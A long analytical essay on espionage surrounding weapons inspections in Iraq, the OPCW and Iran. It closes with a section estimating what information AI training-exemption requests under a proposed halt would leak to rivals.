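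UNMOVIC's results are the best reply to Heritage. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, found that the UN's assessments just before the war were "remarkably close" to what investigators later discovered. In *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, a former IAEA official who analysed the nuclear inspections recalls that governments ignored information from the inspectors, who included American nuclear experts.

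UNMOVIC's record is only a partial test of independent inspectors, because Iraq had almost nothing left to hide. It shows that they could avoid a false alarm, but it is weaker evidence that they could have found a well-hidden weapon. Blix privately believed in 2002 that Iraq still had some hidden weapons. UNMOVIC also had Iraqi cooperation on access, which UNSCOM had often lacked, with 250,000 American-led troops eventually waiting nearby.

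### Iraqi spying on the inspectors

An inspection body can be spied on from outside even if its inspectors are loyal. According to the Heritage Foundation, Iraqi agents bugged the hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices that UNSCOM used, tapped its telephones and listened to its radio communications. They also targeted its field office in Bahrain and UN headquarters in New York. A group of former inspectors estimated in 2002 that only about half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had really surprised Iraq.

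Heritage was arguing that inspections could not disarm Iraq, so it had a reason to emphasise these failures. But its account draws on specialist journals and former inspectors, and Iraq plainly had the ability and a reason to spy on the inspectors. The estimate of half a dozen surprises is based on the judgement of people who were there rather than on Iraqi records, and Iraq could also have guessed some targets without spying.

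In one reported case, the spy worked inside UNSCOM. When Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Ekéus took an UNSCOM interpreter to meet him, and Kamel was shocked to recognise the man as a spy he had planted himself. Heritage takes the story from a 1996 article by Jonathan Tucker in the Nonproliferation Review. Interpreters are an obvious target because they hear everything and an inspection body may have few to choose from. In 2010, Blix could not remember whether UNMOVIC had brought its own interpreters or hired local ones, but he recalled having very few people who spoke Arabic.

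UNMOVIC seems to have kept its targets secret more successfully. Each evening, its chief inspector told the Iraqis when and where the next day's team would set out, but not where it was going. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he never saw any sign that they knew. The Iraq Inquiry describes a December 2002 British intelligence report that Iraqi personnel were observing the inspectors, but this alone would not have revealed their destination. Blix assumed that Iraq had hidden recorders in the hotel rooms where scientists were interviewed. UNMOVIC managed perhaps fewer than ten interviews on its own terms, with no Iraqi official and no visible recorder present.

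### American and British surveillance at the UN

In February 2004 Clare Short, a British cabinet minister until May 2003, accused Britain of spying on the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, before the war. She claimed to have read transcripts of his conversations, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. A UN spokesman replied that any such spying must stop. Short's account is much stronger evidence than a rumour because she was describing documents she had seen in office. But she had resigned over Iraq and produced no transcript, and the British government would not confirm or deny her claim.

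The evidence for a related operation is firmer. In March 2003 the Observer, a British newspaper, published a leaked memorandum in which an official of the US National Security Agency asked for British help in eavesdropping on members of the Security Council, especially six undecided countries whose votes mattered for a resolution on Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, admitted leaking it. The memorandum shows that the two agencies were targeting the UN at the time, but it concerned national delegations, so it does not show that anyone bugged Annan or the inspectors.

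The evidence that Blix was spied on is weaker. He suspected the United States of bugging his office and his home in New York, but Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004) reports that he had no hard evidence. He first became suspicious after trouble with a telephone connection. The Mail & Guardian's *Blix* (2004) reports that he had a UN team search both places for bugs and held sensitive conversations in restaurants or on the street.

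Australian radio claimed more specifically that someone tapped Blix's telephone whenever he was in Iraq and that the United States, Britain and their allies shared the results. Sengupta and Marks, writing for The Independent, traced the claim to a member of Australia's intelligence service, and a senior UN source told them that UNMOVIC was convinced it was a target. Neither source was named, and UNMOVIC's belief doesn't prove that it was spied on. Richard Butler told reporters he had known people were monitoring his calls at UNSCOM, so he held confidential conversations in Central Park, according to The Independent. The newspaper's *UN steps up anti-spying measures as Blix reveals belief he was bugged* reports that a UN spokesman promised more protection against eavesdropping after Short's interview.

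### ElBaradei's telephone calls

In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted phone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats. Three unnamed American officials said the administration was searching the calls for grounds to remove him as head of the IAEA. Officials who had read the transcripts said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing, though some in the administration thought he was helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed such things went on.

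The officials remained anonymous and nobody published a transcript, but the report is fairly credible because several people described the contents of the calls and their account did not flatter their own government. If it is right, the United States used surveillance to influence who led an inspection body as well as to learn about the country under inspection. ElBaradei kept his job when the IAEA's board gave him a third term in 2005.

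### The Russian team in The Hague

The best-documented attack from outside was in April 2018, against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the global ban on such weapons. The OPCW had just analysed the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in England, and was investigating a reported chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Russia had a strong interest in both inquiries.

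The Dutch defence ministry published its account that October. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and hired a car. On 13 April they parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot contained an antenna aimed at the building and equipment for breaking into its wireless network and capturing login details. Dutch intelligence officers interrupted the operation, and the government expelled the four men.

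Dutch officials released photographs of the equipment, the passports and a receipt for a taxi ride from a street next to a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. On the day the Dutch made the case public, the United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers with hacking offences. Russia called the visit a routine trip, which does not explain why there was an antenna in the boot of a hired car. This is the only one of these cases in which a government caught the suspected spies with their equipment and showed it to the public.

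Russia was also a member of the OPCW and had a seat on its Executive Council. It already received the organisation's reports and could question its officials, so it apparently wanted something beyond that access.

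## Iran's accusations against IAEA inspectors

For more than a decade, Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of helping their enemies. The accusations multiplied in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The officials make four claims, and the evidence for them varies widely. The agency acknowledges using intelligence from Iran's enemies, and its confidential reports do reach the press. The claim that it gave Israel secret data, including the names of scientists Israel later killed, is plausible but unproved. Nobody has published evidence that inspectors carried hidden spying devices.

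Some of Iran's early accusations followed the killing of scientists. In January 2012, after a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the killers might have found their targets through the Council's sanctions list and through IAEA interviews with scientists. That September, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation and had survived a bombing himself, told the IAEA's General Conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. His evidence was that inspectors had asked to make an unannounced visit to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow the morning after explosives cut its power lines in August. The agency already made unannounced visits to Iran's enrichment plants, so the timing proves little.

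In September 2023 Iran withdrew the accreditation of several experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allows. It did not publicly accuse any of them of spying. Iran later said it was responding to "the political action" of Britain, France and Germany on the IAEA's board, and added that it could not be expected to place full confidence in inspectors from such states. The agency thinks Iran usually removes inspectors in response to other countries' positions on its nuclear programme. Iran points out that 125 inspectors were still assigned to it at the end of 2024, but the agency complains about the experience it lost.

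### Intelligence from Israel

In 2018 Israel said that its agents had taken 55,000 pages and 55,000 digital files on Iran's past nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, reports that Iran has complained ever since about the IAEA using this material. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the agency has the whole archive. In a report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA (2025) listed third parties among its sources and concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

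Iran replied on 3 June with an 18-page note, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran says the main findings come from "baseless claims presented by the Zionist regime". It argues that an impartial agency cannot rely on a "staunch enemy of Iran" that sabotages Iranian facilities, assassinates Iranian scientists and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

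The complaint has some merit, because a government that wants to isolate Iran has a reason to forge documents or withhold ones that would help Iran's case. But inspectors can check a tip by visiting the site, as they did at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran in September 2018 of storing nuclear equipment there. According to the IAEA, its analysts could not confirm the accusation from satellite images, so the agency did not raise it with Iran. In November the images began to show people scraping and landscaping the ground. The agency asked Iran for an explanation in January 2019 and took samples in February that contained particles of processed uranium.

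Iran says that saboteurs planted the uranium particles that inspectors found at Turquzabad and Varamin, two sites near Tehran. *Sabotage to Spying* (Akbari, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, spoke of a "high likelihood" of sabotage at both. A few days earlier, Iran had shown the IAEA Persian-language official documents, material from Western media and two printed emails, which it said exposed a network of Iranians and foreigners behind the plot. The IAEA found this evidence unconvincing. Years before, it had asked whether the many security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded the saboteurs, and Iran had answered that the cameras were installed only after Israel named the site. The IAEA says that photographs from before then, some of them from Iranian media, show the cameras. Iran denies that its media published any such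 pictures.

Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents had operated in Tehran. But some of the particles matched uranium from experiments at a laboratory in Tehran, and Iran says the laboratory's material has been under the agency's seal since 2003. A saboteur would have had to obtain some of that material or make a convincing copy. The agency acknowledges that it told Iran about this match only recently and that Iran may need more time to answer. The agency also cannot explain some enriched particles it found.

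Iran's objection is stronger at Marivan, where the agency thinks Iran tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in 2003. Inspectors found uranium particles there too, but particles cannot show what kind of explosion took place. The agency's assessment of the explosions probably depends more on documents and photographs, and Iran says some of the photographs came from Israel and may not be authentic.

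Grossi has said that the agency made its own checks and did not simply accept the Israeli documents, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel still benefits when the agency acts on its tips, because it can read the inspectors' findings and learn which of its sources were right, as could the suppliers who gave tips to Hans Blix.

### Confidential reports in the newspapers

The IAEA's director general reports on Iran before each quarterly board meeting, and journalists usually have the text within hours. The report of 31 May 2025 was confidential, but Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quoted it the same day. The agency circulated another confidential report on 13 November 2026, and the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) appeared that morning.

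These leaks do not show that anyone on the agency's staff is disloyal, because the reports go to member states and a diplomat from any of dozens of delegations could be giving them to reporters. The harm is limited because the board often publishes the reports itself. For example, it released the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June and marked "For official use only", after six days.

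The governments entitled to read the agency's reports matter more to Iran than the newspapers do. The United States sits on the agency's board, and Israel is a member with an ambassador there. Both could read in the June 2026 report that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency had seen the vehicles in satellite images that anyone could buy, but its inspectors had used their access under the safeguards agreement to learn what was in the tunnels. An air force choosing targets would want to know both things.

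In an interview that appears in English in Iran Daily's *Iran’s Nuclear Dossier Still Plagued by Politicization* (2025), an Iranian official said that if inspectors entered a bombed site, the agency would report to the board and the board's members would report to their governments. As a result, he said, "confidential, military, and usable information would reach our enemy". He argued, correctly, that the information reaches Iran's enemies under the agency's own rules, and he accused no inspector of breaking them.

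### Iran's collection of the agency's own papers

The IAEA has also accused Iran of spying. In its report of 31 May 2025, the agency said there was "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* quotes the passage and Grossi, who called it "bad". According to Albright and colleagues, the documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. Officials who know the questions can agree on their answers and remove anything that contradicts them.

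In its note in the IAEA's circular, Iran calls the accusation slander and demands that the agency withdraw it. The agency has not published the evidence or explained how Iran got the documents.

*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, Wall Street Journal, 2022) reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to mislead the agency, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods". Six days after the article appeared, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published eight files that he said proved the theft, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022).

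The Journal's documents came from the archive that Israel took in 2018, so this story depends on the same hostile source that Iran objects to elsewhere. The IAEA's own finding makes the story more credible, since admitting that it had lost its secrets would embarrass the agency. But the finding and the story may not be independent, because the 2025 report does not say when Iran collected the documents, and the agency could be describing the same papers from the archive.

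### Whether the agency gave secrets to Israel

On 10 June 2025 the Iranian news agency Fars, citing an unnamed intelligence source, reported that the IAEA had become "an instrument serving the objectives of the Zionist regime". According to the Russian news agency TASS, Fars also alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that sources also told Fars that Iran's classified letters to the IAEA had been secretly passed on, and that newly captured Israeli documents showed "complete coordination" between the IAEA and Israel.

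Iranian media published some of the documents two days later, and they are much less dramatic. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) gives the Iranian interpretation that Grossi had been working with Israeli officials since 2016 to shape the agency's reports. The main evidence is a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016 from Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the agency. But Grossi did not take over the IAEA until late 2019. The request addressed him as chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that control nuclear exports, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*. Another document is an email exchange about a university panel. Iranian media said that the ambassador's correspondent, "Ali", represented the IAEA, but offered no evidence.

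The Jerusalem Post concluded that the rest were public records, routine letters about consultations, and the ambassador's own emails about promoting Israel's position. Both newspapers are Israeli and might be expected to play down the documents, but their descriptions are specific. Iran also had good reason to release its strongest evidence first, because the IAEA's board was about to vote on whether Iran had broken its obligations. Neither newspaper describes a confidential Iranian letter or a list of scientists among the documents.

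If such a letter did turn up in an Israeli file, there would be several ways to explain it:

- An IAEA official gave it to Israel, as Iran alleges.
- Another member state had a copy and passed it on.
- Israel hacked or bugged the agency. The United States had reportedly listened to the calls of Mohamed ElBaradei when he led the agency, and Israel has capable intelligence services of its own.
- Israel took it from Iran, which would have kept copies of its own letters.

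Some evidence supports the last explanation. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, Israel learned that Iran had confidential IAEA reports by stealing Iran's files. Israel could therefore have obtained IAEA papers from those files.

Israel also has innocent reasons to hold letters from the IAEA, because the agency inspects its Soreq Nuclear Research Center. Ynetnews' *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* reports that Grossi said the documents Iran had seized seemed to concern Soreq.

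Iran later published material that suggests theft. In September 2025 its intelligence ministry released what it called another trove of Israeli secrets, including personal photographs of Grossi. The ministry's documentary alleged that Israel had obtained the pictures by spying on him, according to Jordan News' *Iran Publishes Documents on Israel’s Nuclear Program*. If Israel could obtain Grossi's private photographs, it may also have been able to obtain his official papers without his help, though intelligence services do sometimes spy on people who are helping them. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* notes that nobody could independently verify the Iranian claims.

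The gravest accusation concerns the nuclear scientists Israel killed in June 2025. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports that Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, said in July that Grossi himself had given Israel their names. Israel's military named eleven scientists it had killed, and press reports bring the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

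Inspectors meet Iranian scientists and engineers, so some of them would know useful names. In a joint statement with Iran in August 2020, the agency promised to protect all confidential safeguards information, and one person could have broken that promise. But Israel had other sources. It held the weapons programme's archive, and some names were public. The Security Council named Abbasi-Davani in a 2007 sanctions resolution, the kind of list that Iran's diplomat complained about. Abbasi-Davani accused the agency in 2012 and was one of the men killed in June 2025.

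An attacker who wants to kill a target at home needs his name, his address and some idea of when he will be there. An inspector who met the target at a laboratory would be unlikely to know his address or when he would be home.

### Chips in the inspectors' shoes

On 12 July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, alleged that body searches found microchips in inspectors' shoes every time they entered a nuclear facility. "It is a fact, not a slogan, that these inspectors are spies," he said (Iran International, *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges*, 2025). Two weeks later Kayhan, a newspaper under the Supreme Leader's supervision, repeated the allegation and urged Iran to "blind the eyes of Mossad and the CIA" (Iran International, *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says*, 2025).

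Given UNSCOM's history, Nabavian's claim about chips in inspectors' shoes can't be dismissed out of hand. American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's cameras, and its inspectors carried scanners in their backpacks. But people who knew about those operations described them, and American officials confirmed some of them. Nabavian, by contrast, did not name an inspector, give a date, show a chip or explain what the chips could do. Some shoes are made with a small electronic tag for stock control, so even if a chip was found, an expert would need to examine it to tell whether it was a spying device.

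His wording also weakens his claim, because if Iran found chips "every time", it must have had a collection of them by the spring of 2025. Yet the note Iran sent to the IAEA on 3 June, which sets out its grievances in 41 paragraphs and nine conclusions, does not mention spying devices. In the note, Iran even cites the number of inspectors working on the country as proof of its cooperation.

### The suspension law and the bombing

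On 12 June, less than two weeks after the report of 31 May, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, which it accused of giving Israel and the United States intelligence that helped them attack. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July.

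No public evidence shows that the attackers used secret IAEA data. They had the agency's ordinary reports, which named Iran's enrichment plants and gave the size of its uranium stocks. They also had satellites, and Israel had the archive. Nobody has yet published an analysis of the target list like the one William Arkin did for the 1998 air strikes on Iraq.

Under the law, Iran's Supreme National Security Council must approve each inspection, and the IAEA must guarantee the security of nuclear sites. Iran did not apply the second condition literally. Doing so would have ruled out every inspection, because the IAEA cannot stop an air raid.

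Inspections had stopped before the law took effect. The IAEA ended its work in Iran when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Some later returned. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction at Karun, according to a confidential report that Newsday quotes. It had not let them into any of the damaged ones.

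On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped work a second time.

| Period | Undamaged facilities | Facilities damaged in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Regular inspections | Regular inspections |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | At least one visit to each, except Karun | None |
| March to November 2026 | Bushehr power plant only | None |

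This pattern suggests that the bombing did much more than the accusations to keep inspectors out. Iran was already objecting to Israeli intelligence in 2024, but the agency counted 493 inspections there that year. After the June war, Iranian officials called the inspectors spies but still admitted them to 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities. If Iran had mainly feared hidden devices or disloyal inspectors, it would have had as much reason to keep them out of undamaged facilities as out of bombed ones. Access shrank again after the second round of attacks, with no new accusation to explain it.

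Iran also restricted inspectors' access over other disputes. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, citing the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2025 Grossi, whom Iran had supposedly banned from the country, signed an agreement in Cairo with its foreign minister on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution asking for details of its uranium stocks.

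The accusations had some effects of their own. They gave parliament its public reason for the law, under which Iran's security chiefs decided on each visit. They also made Grossi a target. Kayhan had called for his arrest and execution, and a judicial official said Iran might try him in his absence. The effects of the accusations and the bombing are not fully separate, because the bombing made the accusations easier for Iranians to believe.

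Iran probably fears an honest report on the damaged sites most. The report would show whether the bombs had worked and where the uranium was now, which the IAEA needs to know to do its job and anyone planning another raid would need to know too. UNSCOM's trouble came largely from collateral information, such as the movements of Saddam Hussein's guards, but in Iran the very findings that inspectors are supposed to report would help an attacker. Iran also has less defensible reasons to keep inspectors out. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began, and Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Uncertainty about where the uranium is gives Iran bargaining power, and would help it build a weapon in secret if it wanted to.

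In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president, the Associated Press reported. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited the information it held. This worry is more reasonable than the accusation about chips in inspectors' shoes, because the reward might tempt anyone who handles the agency's files.

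At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though it accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

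The argument that information given to the IAEA also reaches the United States and Israel would be a weak reason for Iran to withhold the location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to make their first visit on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is. Iran has also told the agency that the plant was attacked. If so, the attackers probably already know its location.

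## What an AI exemption request would tell a rival

No developer has filed an exemption request to train AI during a halt, but published proposals and existing regulations suggest what one would contain. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require the most disclosure. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a government would have to give the agreement's technical body an estimate of the total computation and access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and would share information about declared runs with both governments.

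The technical body could also make exceptions to the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The draft does not list what an applicant would have to submit, but the board would be unlikely to ask for less than it does for a smaller run.

European regulators ask for less. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has abilities matching the most advanced models, so its developer has extra duties. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, which is probably the closest existing counterpart to an exemption request. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission expects actual or forecast test results, and strongly advises adding the model's architecture, number of parameters (the adjustable values that training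 sets), data and training techniques. A developer that fails to persuade the Commission faces more regulation, but one that failed to persuade a training review board could not build its model, so it would have even more reason to volunteer information.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is much shorter than the file Scher and colleagues describe. The recommended lengths are 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. The form also has fields for the energy used and the number of days the chips ran.

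Safety rules could add another part to the request. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that developers submit a "safety case" before a large run, as operators of nuclear power plants do. This is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, plans for testing it and details of information security.

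A request assembled from these sources would have about eleven fields:

| Field | What a rival could learn | How long it might stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which products or research the applicant is betting on | Until release |
| Chips | How much computing power the applicant can assemble, and from which suppliers | One or two years |
| Site | Location, power supply and other work nearby | Many years |
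| Dates | When the model could be ready | Months |
| Total computation | The size of the bet and, with the chips and dates, how efficiently the chips run | Up to a year |
| Model size | What the model will cost to run and, with the total computation, how much data it needs | Up to a year |
| Data | Suppliers, languages and use of machine-generated text | Years for rare data, less for web pages |
| Training method | How to get the same result with less computation | Months for a small improvement, years for a major one |
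| Expected abilities | What the applicant thinks a larger model can do | Until release |
| Safety tests | Which dangers the applicant can detect and which it may miss | As long as it reuses the tests |
| Security | Where a thief should try first | Until the applicant fixes the weakness |

The lifetimes are rough estimates, since nobody has measured how quickly such secrets lose their value. For training methods, Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a technique that saves 30 percent of the computation equals about four months of general progress. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computation 7.2-fold by one estimate, which equals nearly two years of progress.

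If a halt slowed research everywhere, a stolen method would take longer to become common knowledge. A rival would need its own exemption to use the method lawfully in a large training run, but it could save the method until the halt ended or use it in secret.

### Working out what the applicant left out

An applicant can omit a sensitive number and still give it away through the others. Suppose it asks to use 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a top speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for the total computation, C:

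C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds and H the top speed of each chip. U is utilisation, the share of that top speed that the chips achieve on average. If U is 40 percent, then:

C = 100,000 × 7,776,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26

This is about 620 times the limit in the draft agreement, and about 30 times the computation that Belfield gives for OpenAI's GPT-4.

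Utilisation is an engineering secret. Chips lose time when they wait for data from one another or when a fault stops the run, so U reflects the quality of the developer's network and software. The applicant might leave it out of the file, but a reader with the total, the chips and the dates can look up the chips' top speed and divide:

U = C ÷ (N × L × H) = (6.2 × 10^26) ÷ (1.56 × 10^27) ≈ 0.40

A rival that manages only 25 percent now knows that 40 percent is possible on 100,000 chips. It can also work out that it would need 160,000 of the same chips to match the run in 90 days. It does not learn how to close the gap, because it would need the code to do that. The 40 percent figure is also not very surprising, since both the Commission and Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent in their estimates for other models.

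How closely a reader of the file could estimate utilisation depends on how precisely it states the total. The EU form gives the total to two significant figures to the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator, but only to the nearest order of magnitude to national authorities. In this example, two figures place utilisation between 39.5 and 40.2 percent. A reader who knew only that the total lay between 10^26 and 10^27 could narrow utilisation only to between 6 and 64 percent. The Commission also accepts estimates that may be wrong by 30 percent, which would widen the two-figure range to roughly 28 to 52 percent.

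The reader can also misread an exact figure. Many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, so someone who assumed the wrong number format might calculate 20 percent instead of 40. An average of 40 percent could also describe chips that ran at 50 percent when in use and sat idle a fifth of the time.

The total can also reveal how much data the applicant has. For many language models, a common rule of thumb is:

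C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads in training. (The rule often appears as C = 6ND, but N already stands for chips here.) The 6 arises because each parameter takes about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. If the file gives 10^12 parameters, then:

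D ≈ (6.2 × 10^26) ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 10^14

That is 100 trillion tokens, almost three times the largest figure among the Commission's examples. A rival would conclude that the applicant had found or generated a lot of new text, or planned to use the same text repeatedly. The rival could not tell which from the total, because the rule counts a token again each time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's examples reached about 10 trillion tokens by using the same 61 billion tokens 164 times.

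The rule breaks down in several cases:

- **Models that use only some of their parameters for each token.** P should then count only the active ones, but the EU form asks for the total. If the model had 10^13 parameters and used 10^12 at a time, a reader who entered the total would get a tenth of the true number of tokens.
- **Machine-generated data.** The Commission counts the computation spent on generating private training data, including samples the developer throws away. If half the total went on this, the model would train on only about 50 trillion tokens.
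- **Very long texts.** The model relates each token to those before it, and the rule ignores this work, which grows with the length of the text.
- **Other kinds of model.** The Commission offers the rule only for some large language models, and uses the chip formula for an image generator.

A reader who also had the description of the architecture could correct for some of these errors.

### What a series of requests adds

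Imagine that a developer files the following over ten months, with no code attached:

| Month | Filing | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5,000 chips for 30 days, to test training across two sites | One site will soon be too small |
| May | 100,000 chips for 90 days from September, across both sites | The test worked |
| July | Revision: half the parameters, twice the data | The developer wants a model that is cheap to run, and has the data |
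| August | Revision: start moves to December | Chips or electricity are late |
| October | Withdrawal of a separate request to train a video model | Video has lost out to the main project |

Each filing is unremarkable on its own, but together they suggest that the developer is building a language model for mass use, will finish training it in March and has put video aside. A competitor could use this capability roadmap to time its own release or decide which projects to drop.

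A rival could also learn from the forecasts in exemption requests how much the applicant expects its models to improve with more computing power. Suppose the applicant predicts in one request that a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations will fail 20 percent of the tasks in a test, and in a later one that a model trained with 6 × 10^26 will fail 10 percent. If each further hundredfold increase in computation also halves the failures, a model trained with 6 × 10^28 operations would fail 5 percent. The rival could therefore estimate the ability of models that the applicant has not yet proposed. Test scores are often less regular than this, and the applicant may be wrong, but its forecasts would still help the rival understand its investments.

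Regulators need updates, so such a series would build up without anyone asking for a roadmap. In the EU, a developer whose model the Commission has accepted as an exception must notify it again if the facts change substantially. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would report even small changes to a training run as they made them. Every 90 days, governments would also submit a register of large groups of chips, listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. A reader could compare two registers to see what a country had bought or moved in between.

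Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that even bare confirmations of a developer's compliance may reveal the timing of its experiments. An intelligence service could combine them with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. It could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better AI, so an applicant cannot know when it applies what its records will eventually reveal. Daley presents this as a risk to plan for and does not describe a case where it has happened.

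The rival could easily draw the wrong conclusions. The August delay might have nothing to do with chips or electricity, and developers abandon projects for many reasons. Applicants might also mislead the rival by requesting more chips than they need or filing for runs they don't intend to carry out. But false requests would waste the board's time, and an applicant caught making them could lose its permission to train. The board could also limit how often anyone may query the files.

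### Why the files would expose unrelated work

Vaynman and Volpe's two measures of military technologies help explain why an AI inspection is likely to reveal more than a nuclear one. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart in all four respects. Military and civilian models can run on identical chips in identical buildings, and converting a data centre may require only new software, so an inspector has to look at the code or the model itself.

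Widespread use of a technology makes close inspection more dangerous, because other systems may rely on the same technology and share its weaknesses, and unrelated work may take place on the same site. Nuclear plants are usually separate from other activities. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the IAEA to steal secrets from the country's nuclear industry, but they mentioned no danger to anything outside that industry.

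A large group of AI chips is harder to isolate because, as Daley points out, the same group may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Suppose a site has 150,000 chips and the applicant states that 100,000 will be free from December. Anyone reading the request learns that other work needs the remaining 50,000, and may be able to guess what that work is from the site's owner and security rules.

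The draft by Scher and colleagues asks governments to keep AI chips away from unrelated computers, which would help with shared buildings but not with shared chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers a regime based on the same draft, says that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would also need to monitor how people ran AI models. That would increase the exposure, because inspectors would be watching the computers that serve customers and government departments every day.

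Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fall into their "dead zone", where rivals almost never reach an agreement. Such limits require inspectors to separate military from civilian uses. A ban on all large training runs requires them only to separate those runs from other computing, which is probably easier because a large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Exemptions partly bring back the problem of distinguishing uses, since a board that approves a run for medical research has to check that the model is for medicine.

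Widespread use does not always prevent an agreement either. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 even though chemicals are everywhere in the civilian economy and companies had pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. But chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, while AI is spreading through both armies and businesses.

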